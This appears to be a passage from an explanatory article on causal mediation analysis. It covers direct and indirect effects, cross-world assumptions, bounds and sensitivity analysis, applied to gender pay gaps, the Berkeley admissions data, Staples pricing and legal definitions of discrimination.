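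This can reverse the comparison, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 10,000 babies are born to smokers and 10,000 to non-smokers, 200 babies in each group have a serious defect, and all the babies with a defect are small.

| Low-weight babies | Non-smokers: births | Non-smokers: deaths | Smokers: births | Smokers: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a defect | 200 | 40 (20%) | 200 | 44 (22%) |
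| Without a defect | 300 | 6 (2%) | 800 | 24 (3%) |
| All | 500 | 46 (9.2%) | 1,000 | 68 (6.8%) |

Smoking raises the death rate in both rows, yet low-weight babies of smokers die less often overall than those of nonsmokers. The 500 extra low-weight babies in the smokers' group are mostly healthy babies that smoking made smaller, and they lower the group's death rate.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured everything it depends on. Loh and Ananth (2025), in *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, studied a related case in records of 203,990 births at 19 American hospitals. Pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure, often leads to early delivery. When they treated early delivery as the only mediator, pre-eclampsia appeared to directly *reduce* deaths around birth (risk ratio 0.60, 95% confidence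 interval 0.52 to 0.71).

They then took account of three conditions that can arise after pre-eclampsia and affect both early delivery and survival: separation of the placenta, poor growth in the womb, and infection of the membranes. The apparent protection persisted. If collider bias caused it, the important common causes are missing from those records. In a rival explanation, the fetuses-at-risk approach, the crossover results from the choice of denominator. This approach divides deaths at a given week by all the pregnancies still under way, not only by the babies born that week.

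### What has to be true

Natural direct and indirect effects need more assumptions than a total effect does. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, sets them out formally. For the pay example, and allowing for any variables that the analyst has measured and adjusted for, they amount to this:

- nothing hidden affects both gender and pay;
- nothing hidden affects both gender and experience;
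- nothing hidden affects both experience and pay;
- no common cause of experience and pay is itself affected by gender, even if the analyst has measured it.

In a drug trial, randomly assigning the drug prevents confounding between the drug and the mediator, and between the drug and the outcome. It doesn't prevent confounding between the mediator and the outcome, because the mediator's value isn't randomly assigned. Researchers could randomise the mediator as well, but then they couldn't see how the drug affects it, which is one of the two steps in the indirect effect.

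Drive violates the third assumption. Recording it would remove the false bonus, since driven men and women with long experience both earn 70,000, but it would reveal another problem. The natural direct effect depends on what women without drive would earn if they had long experience, as 25 of the 100 men do. The firm has no such women, so an analyst would have to guess their pay from other groups. Mediation analysis therefore also requires positivity, which means having enough people in every combination of characteristics that the calculation uses. Miles remarks that researchers give this condition less attention in mediation than when they estimate total effects.

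The fourth assumption is the hardest to meet in a study of careers. Suppose gender affects the job role people get, and role affects both experience and pay. Role confounds experience and pay if the analyst ignores it, but holding it fixed leaves out the part of gender's effect that runs through role. Even a perfect measure of role doesn't solve the problem. As with the longest path through job grade earlier, the calculation needs both the role an employee would have as a woman and the role she would have as a man.

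*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) shows that a linear model avoids the need for this assumption. If gender changes role by the same fixed amount for everyone, the analyst can deduce a person's role under one gender from their role under the other. The answer then depends on the linear model being right.

Whether a variable is a mediator can also depend on when the exposure occurs. *Early Life Ambient Air Pollution and Child Neurodevelopment* notes that birth weight and prematurity may be mediators when a study concerns pollution during pregnancy, but that gestational age comes before any exposure after birth and so can play a different role. The review adds that a coefficient adjusted for a mediator is not automatically a direct effect, and that such an adjustment doesn't by itself prove that a study is biased.

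### An assumption that no experiment can test

Even with no hidden common causes of the ordinary kind, the mediation formula needs one more assumption:

Y(woman, m) ⊥ M(man)

The pay employees would get as women with a given level of experience must be independent of the experience they would have gained as men. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because the two quantities belong to different versions of the same person's life.

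In the firm with two pay scales, women with long experience average 56,000, which is 4,000 less than men with long experience. Suppose this average combines two types of employee in equal numbers. As women with long experience, one type would earn 60,000, the same as men, and the other only 52,000. Type doesn't affect men's pay or women's chances of gaining experience, but it might affect men's chances.

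| Who would gain long experience as men? | Natural direct effect |
|---|---|
| 70% of each type | −3,400 |
| All of the type with no penalty, 40% of the other | −2,200 |
| All of the type with the 8,000 penalty, 40% of the other | −4,600 |

The payroll would be identical in all three cases. Any experiment that assigned people's experience or, if it were possible, their gender would also give the same results in all three. Telling the cases apart would require observing the same people's experience as men and their pay as women. Robins and Greenland noted in 1992 that this would take a trial in which each person lived through both conditions, with everything restored to its starting point in between.

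Andrews and Didelez offer knee replacement as a realistic case. Surgery might improve quality of life partly by letting people walk faster. Suppose a gene damages natural knee joints and also causes bad scarring after operations. In people who don't have surgery, the gene slows walking. In people who do, it no longer affects walking, because the joint is artificial, but the scarring lowers their quality of life. Nothing confounds walking speed and quality of life within either group. But the gene affects both walking speed without surgery and quality of life with surgery, so the formula gives the wrong result.

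Andrews and Didelez simulated the hypothetical gene's effects under 327,680 combinations of settings. When the outcome was either good or poor quality of life, the formula missed the true direct effect by at most four percentage points under settings they considered plausible. Because the effect itself was small, that error was almost 70% of it.

The cross-world assumption is sufficient but not always necessary. If the direct effect on each person is the same at every level of the mediator, it doesn't matter which level that person would have had if the cause had been different. The answers in the three cases above differ only because long experience changes the penalty.

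### Interventional effects

Interventional effects also avoid the assumption, because they depend on the range of experience in a group rather than on what each person's experience would have been. They replace the experience that an employee would have had as a man with a random draw from the experience that men in general would have. In principle, a firm could do something like this by assigning experience at random, with the same probabilities as for men.

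Interventional effects also allow for common causes of the mediator and the outcome that the exposure affects, such as job role, if the analyst has measured them. Loh and Ananth chose interventional effects for this reason. These effects still require that no unmeasured variable affects both the mediator and the outcome, so they would not correct for drive.

Using the direct and indirect versions changes the question. They don't always add up to the total effect, and the indirect version may not describe mediation at all. In the firm described earlier, being a woman limits experience only in engineering, and experience raises pay only in sales. Suppose half the staff work in each job, with equal numbers of men and women in each. In engineering, 80% of men and 20% of women have long experience, while in sales 50% of each do. Long experience adds 20,000 to pay in sales and nothing in engineering.

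At this firm, being a woman has no indirect effect on any individual's pay through experience, but the interventional indirect effect is −3,000. Across the firm, 65% of men and 35% of women have long experience. Assigning experience by lottery with the women's odds instead of the men's would lower everyone's chance of long experience by 30 percentage points, including that of the sales staff. The sales staff's average pay would then fall by 6,000, and the firm's average by 3,000.

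Gender doesn't affect which job people do here, so the analyst can fix the problem by running a separate lottery within each job, which makes the effect zero. If gender did affect the job, separate lotteries would not reliably work. Miles proves this and gives an example with a yes-or-no outcome in which the interventional indirect effect can approach 25 percentage points even though no individual has an indirect effect.

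Two developers of these methods, VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, had already argued that such cases would be extremely unusual, because they require no overlap between the people whose mediator responds to the exposure and those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that ruling out the case is itself an assumption, and that even under that assumption the interventional effect can have the wrong sign. The example of the engineers and sales staff suggests that at least partial separation is plausible.

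A director who wants to reduce a pay gap may do better to ask how far the gap would shrink if women's experience were distributed like men's than to ask how gender affects pay. *Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework* (Didden, 2024) separates these two questions. One version of the first question starts from the observed gap and doesn't require the analyst to define a causal effect of gender. The analyst should report the result as a forecast about a policy.

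Another alternative is to split the exposure into parts. At the firm, gender might matter both when managers hand out postings and when they set salaries. If the firm could hide employees' gender from the people who set salaries while leaving postings as they are, it could directly measure the part of the effect that comes through salary decisions. Andrews and Didelez describe these as separable effects, which experiments can test at least in principle because each employee needs to be observed under only one set of conditions.

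### How much hidden influence would it take?

An analyst who suspects a hidden confounder can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is a sensitivity analysis. At the firm where drive matters, women with long experience earn 3,333 more than men with long experience. A hidden trait would create a false difference equal to its effect on pay multiplied by the difference in how common it is:

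10,000 × (100% − 66.7%) = 3,333

The analyst doesn't know these figures but can try different values. A trait worth 5,000 would have to be 67 percentage points more common among the women to explain the whole difference. A trait worth less than 3,333 could not explain the whole difference even if all the women had it and none of the men did. Someone who knows the firm can then judge whether such a trait is likely.

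Loh and Ananth derived corresponding formulas for risk ratios. In the version for a single mediator, a hidden factor multiplies the apparent direct effect by:

[1 + (γ − 1)π₁] / [1 + (γ − 1)π₀]

Here γ is how many times the factor multiplies the risk of death, and π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the exposed and unexposed groups that have it. For pre-eclampsia, the whole expression has to equal 0.60 if the true direct effect is nil. Suppose 10% of the pre-eclampsia group have the factor:

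| Share of the other group with the factor | Increase in risk needed to explain the result |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21-fold |
| 30% | 6-fold |
| 50% | 3-fold |

Loh and Ananth conclude from their calculations that the factor would need a strong influence on mortality, and they leave the paradox unresolved. Serious birth defects could affect mortality that strongly, but they would also have to be much more common in the group without pre-eclampsia once the timing of delivery is held fixed.

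### Bounds instead of a single answer

Unlike sensitivity analysis, bounds don't require a guess about what is missing. They give the whole range of effects that fit the data under the assumptions the analyst is willing to keep. At the firm with two pay scales, for example, −4,600 and −2,200 are the extremes that remain after dropping only the cross-world assumption. The range doesn't shrink to a point as the sample grows, the way a confidence interval does.

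For yes-or-no variables, Andrews and Didelez give a formula that Robins and Richardson published. In the firm with bonuses, 90% of people with long experience and 20% of people with short experience earn more than 50,000, whatever their gender. We want to know how many of 100 employees would earn that much if they had men's experience but the firm set their pay as it does for women.

1. As men, 70 would have long experience. As women with long experience, 90 of the 100 would earn more than 50,000. At least 60 and at most 70 people belong to both groups.
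2. As men, 30 would have short experience. As women with short experience, 20 of the 100 would earn more than 50,000. Between none and 20 people belong to both groups.
3. Adding these gives between 60 and 90 people, compared with the 69 who earn that much as men.

The natural direct effect therefore lies between −9 and +21 percentage points. The cross-world assumption implies that it is exactly zero, but the data do not support zero more than any other value in that range.

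Published bounds on direct and indirect effects are often wide. In one of Andrews and Didelez's simulations, they ran from −42 to +57 percentage points. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) studied HIV patients in Nigeria to find out whether some drugs controlled the virus better because patients took them more reliably. Side effects complicate the question because the drugs cause them and they may affect both how reliably patients take the drugs and their health. Without cross-world assumptions, the bounds were wide and included an indirect effect of zero, however the analysis handled side effects. In that study, the cross-world assumptions narrowed the bounds more than the assumptions about side effects did.

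### Bounds for one person

All these figures are averages, but the woman with short experience might ask whether she herself would have earned more as a man. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) presents a method for such questions. The method assumes that the graph is correct, that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones, and that the record of the case is complete.

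Suppose she works at the firm with bonuses and earns less than 50,000. Of 100 employees, 60 would have short experience as women and 30 as men. Even if all 30 are among the 60, the chance that she would still have had short experience as a man is at most a half. In the same way, 80 in 100 would have low pay with short experience and 10 in 100 with long, so the chance that long experience would have left her with low pay is at most one in eight. Together these give at most a 56% chance of low pay as a man:

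0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.5625

The smallest possible chance is zero, so the probability that her low pay depended on her gender is between 44% and 100%. If being a woman never helps anyone gain experience, and gaining experience never lowers anyone's pay, Zhou and Sun's results narrow the range to a single figure, 44%.

The method also bounds the direct and indirect parts of an effect. In an invented example, an industrial reactor shuts down after a cooling fault and a problem with its feed. The cooling fault can cause a shutdown through temperature alone or by also raising the pressure.

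| Part of the explanation | Probability that it made the difference |
|---|---|
| Cooling fault, total | 67% to 97% |
| Cooling fault, not through pressure | 54% to 83% |
| Cooling fault, through pressure | 7% to 24% |
| Feed problem, total | 12% to 22% |

These ranges are wide but narrow enough to support a decision. Repairing the cooling would have been more likely to prevent the shutdown than correcting the feed in every model that fits the data, and most of the fault's influence did not go through pressure.

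Real data were less helpful. Zhou and Sun used an American health survey of 5,530 adults to study people who were inactive, rated their diet as fair or poor, and had both heart disease and the most severe category of high blood pressure. For someone like this, the probability that the blood-pressure outcome depended on inactivity was between 1% and 100%. For heart disease it was between 51% and 97%, or between 27% and 100% after allowing for sampling error, because only 42 people matched. Even the narrower range depends on the assumption that heart disease comes before high blood pressure, whereas doctors usually regard high blood pressure as a cause of heart disease.

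## What have studies of real pay, admission and price data found?

Most comparisons of real groups start from a database query that averages an outcome for each group. At the invented firm, a query for average pay by gender would return 54,000 for men and 48,000 for women. In *Bias in OLAP Queries*, Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu (2018) describe HypDB, a program that rewrites such queries to estimate total and direct effects. They tried it on the records behind three well-known arguments about unfair treatment, over American incomes, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, and the online prices of Staples, an office-supplies retailer.

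### How HypDB rewrites a query

For the total effect, HypDB goes through these steps:

1. Find the direct causes of the grouping variable, and split the records into blocks that agree on all of them.
2. Discard any block that contains only one of the two groups.
3. Average the outcome for each group within each remaining block.
4. Combine the block averages, weighting each block by its share of the remaining records.

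For the direct effect, it also splits the records by the outcome's other direct causes, which it treats as mediators. It then uses the mediation formula to apply the same mix of mediators to both groups. At the firm, the records would be split into long and short experience, and the direct effect would be zero.

Salimi and colleagues introduce the method with a company choosing between two airlines. American Airlines had fewer delays than United at four airports combined but more at each one, because it flew more often from airports where delays were rare. They also ran 1,000 random queries comparing airlines. After they rewrote the queries, more than 10% of the significant differences stopped being significant, and in 20% of cases the direction reversed.

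HypDB also analyzed simulated records in which lung cancer affects car accidents only indirectly, mainly by making people tired. The accident rate was 60% without cancer and 77% with it. HypDB estimated the total effect at about 14 percentage points and found no significant direct effect, which matches how the simulation worked.

Gender is a harder case because HypDB has to find the adjustment variables from the data. It can identify the causes of a grouping variable only if at least two of them do not affect each other directly, since those two then form a collider at the grouping variable. For a variable with a single cause, HypDB adjusts for the variable's Markov boundary, excluding the outcome. The boundary is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about that variable. Independence tests cannot distinguish a variable with one cause from a variable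 with none, so HypDB would treat gender the same way. At the firm with bonuses, gender's boundary is experience, so HypDB would adjust for the mediator and report a total effect of zero.

### High incomes in the census

The three disputes produced these results:

| Comparison | Original query | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census: high income, men minus women | 19 points | Under 2 points | 1 point |
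| Berkeley: admission, men minus women | About 16 points | Not reported | −5 points |
| Staples: price measure, low income minus high | 1 point | Under 1 point | 0 |

The census extract has 48,842 records and is a standard test set in research on fair algorithms. In it, 30% of men and 11% of women had incomes above 50,000 dollars. HypDB's direct comparison nearly removes this 19-point difference, but so does its estimate of the total effect. The second result is suspicious because nothing in a census file causes a person's gender, so the total effect should equal the full 19 points unless the sample is skewed. HypDB probably adjusted for variables that gender affects, or for differences created by how the sample was selected.

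Salimi and colleagues report that marital status accounts for most of the bias in the query, with a "responsibility" score of 0.58, followed by education with 0.13. Their formula simplifies to the strength of each variable's association with gender, divided by the sum of those strengths, and does not use income. The scores therefore show that marital status differs between the men and women in the file much more than education does, not that it explains 58% of the income gap. A separate part of the output links marriage to high income.

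Married men outnumber married women in the file, and Salimi and colleagues suspect a problem with the income field. They write that it contains adjusted gross income from tax forms, which for couples who file jointly "could be household income". They cite no source for this, but the counts give it some support. A survey of the whole population would include about as many wives as husbands, so the file must be missing many wives. This could happen if a couple's joint income was recorded under the husband's name, or if women who had no paid work were left out.

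If the suspicion is right, the direct comparison is no evidence either way about equal pay. A husband and wife who filed jointly would have the same recorded income whatever each earned, so comparing married men with married women would hide any pay gap. Salimi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use this data set to investigate gender discrimination, although several earlier papers had done so.

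### Admissions at Berkeley

In autumn 1973, Berkeley's six largest graduate departments admitted about 45% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. When the program HypDB compared applicants within departments, the gap reversed, with adjusted admission rates of 32% for women and 27% for men. An earlier program, FairTest, had found no significant difference after accounting for department.

The departments' own figures show where the reversal comes from:

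| Department | Share of men's applications | Share of women's applications | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 20% | 1% | 60% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 16% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |

Half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. As at the firm with two pay scales, the size of the direct effect depends on whose mediators the analyst uses, which here means whose choice of departments. If women had applied to departments in the same proportions as men and kept their own admission rate in each, 51% would have got in, against 44% of the men. If men had applied in the same proportions as women, both rates would have been 30%. Department A accounts for most of the difference between these results,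 because it strongly favoured women and received many more applications from men.

Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell concluded in their original 1975 analysis that the admissions committees had on the whole been fair. They attributed the overall gap to earlier education and socialisation, which steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

The records contain no measure of applicants' qualifications, and Salimi and colleagues say this rules out a causal reading. If the women who applied to department A were better qualified than the men, an equal admission rate there would be a sign of bias against the women. Any hidden factor that affects both the choice of department and the admission decision also creates a risk of collider bias. The statistician William Kruskal discussed one possible factor, the applicant's state of residence, with Bickel.

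### Prices at Staples

In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Staples website showed some customers higher prices, and that people in poorer areas were more likely to see them. The company appeared to set prices according to how close a customer was to a competitor's shop. HypDB analysed 988,871 records and found the same pattern. Income had no direct effect on price, but people with low incomes tended to live further from competitors, and people who lived further away paid more.

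income → distance from competitors → price

Before adjustment, the low-income group averaged 0.06 on HypDB's price measure and the high-income group averaged 0.05, a small difference but a statistically significant one with nearly a million records. In the direct comparison, both groups averaged 0.58. This large increase suggests that the adjustment gave most of the weight to an unusual set of customers, so the equality of the two averages is more informative than their size.

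Salimi and colleagues argue that finding the indirect path is important for deciding whether the discrimination was intended. The path is useful evidence, but a company that wanted to charge poorer people more could do so by using distance, and its records would look the same. The path is more useful for choosing a remedy. If the pricing formula never used income, removing income would change nothing, whereas removing distance would close the gap.

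### Two pay studies that seem to disagree

Analyses of pay use longer lists of mediators, and their results differ widely. Didden studied 11,924 employees in western Germany in 2017. Men earned 21.94 euros an hour on average, and women earned 16.96. She asked how much the gap in the logarithm of hourly wages would shrink if men and women had the same distribution of ten characteristics. Two of these describe education, and one is years of work experience relative to age. The other seven describe the job: whether it requires a degree, time with the company, industry, seniority, full-time work, flexible hours and occupational prestige.

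| Hypothetical change | Reduction in the gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both sexes get the whole sample's mix of all ten | 85.6% | 69.4% to 104.0% |
| Women get the job characteristics and experience of men of the same age and education | 71.2% | 63.4% to 80.2% |
| Both sexes get the whole sample's rate of full-time work | 29.8% | 20.2% to 40.0% |
| Women get the experience of men of the same age and education | 26.5% | 20.9% to 32.6% |

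In *Causal Mechanisms of the Gender Pay Gap* (2026), Razack, Yee and colleagues analysed data on 1,057,573 full-time workers in the United States. They compared two conventional methods with a neural network built around a causal graph. All three methods gave a direct wage penalty of about 30% for women, with smaller effects through occupation and industry. The neural network gave a total effect of 52.6%, but Razack and colleagues do not treat this as their main result because it depends heavily on one restriction they placed on the graph.

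The headline figures can't be compared directly, because the German 86% is a share of the gap and the American 30% is a share of the wage. Didden's averages imply that women's typical hourly wage was about 23% below men's. The first change in the table would reduce that gap to about 4%, and the second to about 7%. The American direct penalty is still several times as large as either.

The choice of mediators could explain much of this. The American study measures two indirect paths, so any effect of gender through other paths, such as years of experience, is counted as direct unless occupation and industry capture it. At the invented firm, an analyst who recorded industry but not experience would report the whole 6,000 gap as direct.

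*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024), another American analysis, found a gender pay gap of $7.91 an hour in a 2015 survey, most of which remained among people with the same education and occupation. Among managers with college degrees, women earned $13.77 an hour less than men. The paper suggests that some of the remainder may come from time out of work to look after children, and some from discrimination in promotion or differences in bargaining. By contrast, *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (2024) compares men and women with the same career history. A large remaining gap would point to how employers set wages, while a small one would point to differences in career history.

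The populations differ too. In the German sample, 90% of men but 40% of women worked full time, and when Didden changed one characteristic at a time for both sexes, full-time work mattered most. The American study includes only full-time workers, so it cannot measure effects that act through full-time work. Excluding part-time workers should make the American gap smaller rather than larger, unless selecting full-time workers introduces collider bias.

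A direct penalty of 30% is also hard to reconcile with official American statistics, which for years have put the unadjusted gap in median weekly earnings among full-time workers below 20%. Differences in the years covered, the measure of pay or the control variables might account for the discrepancy, but the 30% figure calls for caution until someone explains it.

The choice of statistical method can change the result even with the same data. Labour economists often use the Oaxaca–Blinder method, which fits a separate wage equation for each sex. It divides the pay gap into an "explained" part, due to different characteristics, and an "unexplained" part, due to different returns to those characteristics. At the firm with two pay scales, the explained part is 5,400 if the analyst values experience at women's rates and 6,000 at men's. *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* found that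 the unexplained part fell by up to 39% when the analysis compared only similar men and women and used a more flexible wage equation. Matching men with women gave estimates up to 50% smaller.

The studies also measure different things. Razack and colleagues estimate an effect of gender with the mediators held fixed. Didden uses the interventional approach to forecast the result of a policy, and her largest figure comes from giving both sexes the same overall mix. At the original invented firm, 55% of men and 55% of women would then have long experience. The gap would close, but women's average pay would rise by only 3,000, and men's would fall by 3,000.

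Similarly, in the German results, about 59% of the 86% reduction comes from lower wages for men. Giving both sexes the same rate of full-time work would lower men's typical hourly wage by about 7% and raise women's by less than 1%. A government that wanted to raise women's pay would learn more from the second row of the table, in which only women's jobs and experience change.

Didden's forecast assumes that no hidden factor affects both these characteristics and pay, and that employers would keep paying for them as they do now. She acknowledges that working conditions might change for everyone if, for example, many more men worked part time.

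### Does the direct effect measure discrimination?

American courts have sometimes defined discrimination in terms close to a direct effect. Researchers most often quote a passage from the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.* (1996). A white supervisor dismissed Cathy Carson, who was also white, before her probation ended and replaced her with another white employee. Carson argued that race was the reason.

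According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race or sex and "everything else had remained the same". The court gave the example of an employer that keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of the staff, but keeps white workers if they rank in the top half. A black worker who ranks above 60% of the staff would lose a job that a white worker of the same rank would keep. Hiring another black worker afterwards would not undo the discrimination.

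Pearl calls the natural direct effect a literal translation of this test. The Seventh Circuit is only one of the federal appeals courts, so its wording does not settle the law nationwide.

At the invented firm, the woman with short experience would earn the same 40,000 if she were a man with short experience, so she could not show discrimination in her salary. But the test applies to each decision separately. If her managers would have given her an early posting had she been a man, they discriminated when they handed out the postings. Her sex then affected her pay indirectly, through its direct effect on that earlier decision, and an audit of salaries alone would miss this.

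The argument is harder to make when the earlier decision was not the employer's or cannot be identified. Women at Berkeley may have avoided some departments because of their own interests, because those departments had a reputation for treating women badly, or because schools had discouraged them years before. The admissions table would be the same in each case. Razack and colleagues similarly argue that occupation is not a neutral control, because norms and institutions influence who enters which job. Holding occupation fixed compares men's and women's pay within occupations, but doesn't show whether they had the same chance to enter them.

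Using the mediator can itself be illegal. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company's requirement that applicants for its better-paid jobs have a high-school diploma. The requirement was the same for everyone, but fewer black applicants had a diploma, and the company could not show that the jobs needed one.

A direct effect of zero does not rule out deliberate discrimination. Suppose an admissions committee never sees an applicant's sex but guesses it from the personal statement and marks down those it thinks are women. In a causal graph that includes the statement, the effect of sex on admission is entirely indirect, because it passes through the statement.

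### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means using a protected characteristic in a decision, from disparate impact, which means harm from a rule that appears neutral. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) link disparate treatment to the direct path in a causal graph. They divide the causes of disparate impact into indirect paths, which run through mediators, and spurious paths, which run through common causes.

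"Spurious" here means only that the characteristic does not cause the difference, which may still be unfair. For example, Zhang and Bareinboim count redlining by neighbourhood as discrimination even if race did not determine where anyone lived.

Their causal explanation formula divides the observed gap between two groups. For women compared with men, it is:

observed gap = spurious effect + indirect effect − direct effect of the reverse change

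The last term is what women would gain from being on the men's pay scale, so it has a minus sign. All three parts appear if the firm with two pay scales also has a northern site that pays everybody an extra 5,000. Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women work there, only because of who lived nearby when each site opened. Men then earn 57,000 on average and women 47,200.

| Part | How to calculate it for the women | Amount |
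|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Give them men's experience and pay scale, then compare them with the actual men | −1,000 |
| Indirect | Replace men's experience with their own, still on the men's pay scale | −6,000 |
| Direct | Move them from the men's pay scale to their own | −2,800 |
| Observed gap | | −9,800 |

The parts add up because the formula removes them in a fixed order. Their sizes also depend on the graph. If managers had sent women to the southern site, site would be a mediator, and the 1,000 would move from the spurious part to the indirect part, even though the payroll could be identical.

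Zhang and Bareinboim's formula identifies routes by which a gap arises, but people still have to decide which routes are acceptable. A court might accept a pay difference due to a regional allowance and reject one due to unequal postings, although both routes are indirect.

### Is the bias in the system or in society?

*From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes sorting biases by where they arise. It starts from a scheme by Paola Lopez, a mathematician who studies technology and society. Lopez classifies biases by whether the data differ systematically from reality and, if they do, whether inequality in society is the reason.

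| Kind of bias | Do the data misrepresent reality? | Example from Austria's public employment service |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Yes, but not because of inequality | Predicting job chances after COVID-19 from earlier records |
| Socio-technical | Yes, because of inequality | Recording only two genders when the law recognises others |
| Societal | No | Predicting lower chances for women because they do find work less often |

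The Austrian employment service designed an algorithm to predict whether job seekers would find work. People with middling chances would get support, while those with high or low chances would not. The model lowered the predicted chances of women, people with caring responsibilities and citizens of non-European countries. Even accurate predictions can worsen inequality if the service uses them to withhold help. Lopez suggests that the service could instead use the same predictions to find where help is needed.

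Fahimi and colleagues argue that developers can fix a socio-technical bias inside the system, but that a societal bias needs political or economic action. This distinction can keep developers from adjusting a model when the problem lies elsewhere. For example, if the census income field contains household income, the error is probably technical, and somebody should correct the measurement before anyone uses it to judge employers.

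The pay example is hard to classify as either societal or socio-technical bias. A model trained on the firm's records would accurately reproduce a real inequality, so the bias would count as societal. But the firm created that inequality through its own postings and could end it without waiting for society to change. Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two is not always clear.

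The method also depends on an explanation that reveals the bias. Fahimi and colleagues demonstrate it with SHAP, looking for a protected characteristic, or a proxy for it, among the influential inputs. A marginal attribution would give gender zero at the invented firm, so an auditor would have to know already that experience reflects unequal postings to recognize it as a proxy for gender.

### Can gender be a cause?

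Calling the 6,000 gap an effect of gender assumes that gender can have effects. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that something can be a cause only if it could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. On his view, "she did well on the exam because she is a woman" means only that women did better on average than men. Pearl and others reply that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it, as the moon causes tides although nobody can move it.

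Some researchers avoid the dispute by studying perceived gender, which an experiment can change. Didden mentions putting a screen between job candidates and the people judging them, so that the judges cannot see whether a candidate is a man or a woman. This isolates how decision-makers respond to gender, but leaves out any effect gender had on the candidates' education and careers before they applied.

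Didden notes that an analyst could in theory isolate the same path in existing pay records by holding every other mediator equal. The analyst would need a complete list of those mediators, because the effect of any missing one would be mistaken for a response to perceived gender. This is another reason not to treat the 30% that remained in the American study as a measure of employers' prejudice.

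Didden's own analysis starts from the observed gap, so it does not depend on whether gender is a cause. The firm's director could do the same by replacing "being a woman lowers average pay by 6,000" with "if managers gave women the same early postings as men, women's average pay would rise by 6,000", provided that postings alone account for the difference in experience. Holland could accept the second statement because the firm could test it.

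The rewording is harder for Berkeley, because "Gender affected which departments people applied to" might refer to schooling, parents' expectations, the behaviour of particular departments or all three. Each would need a different experiment, and a university could change only some of them.
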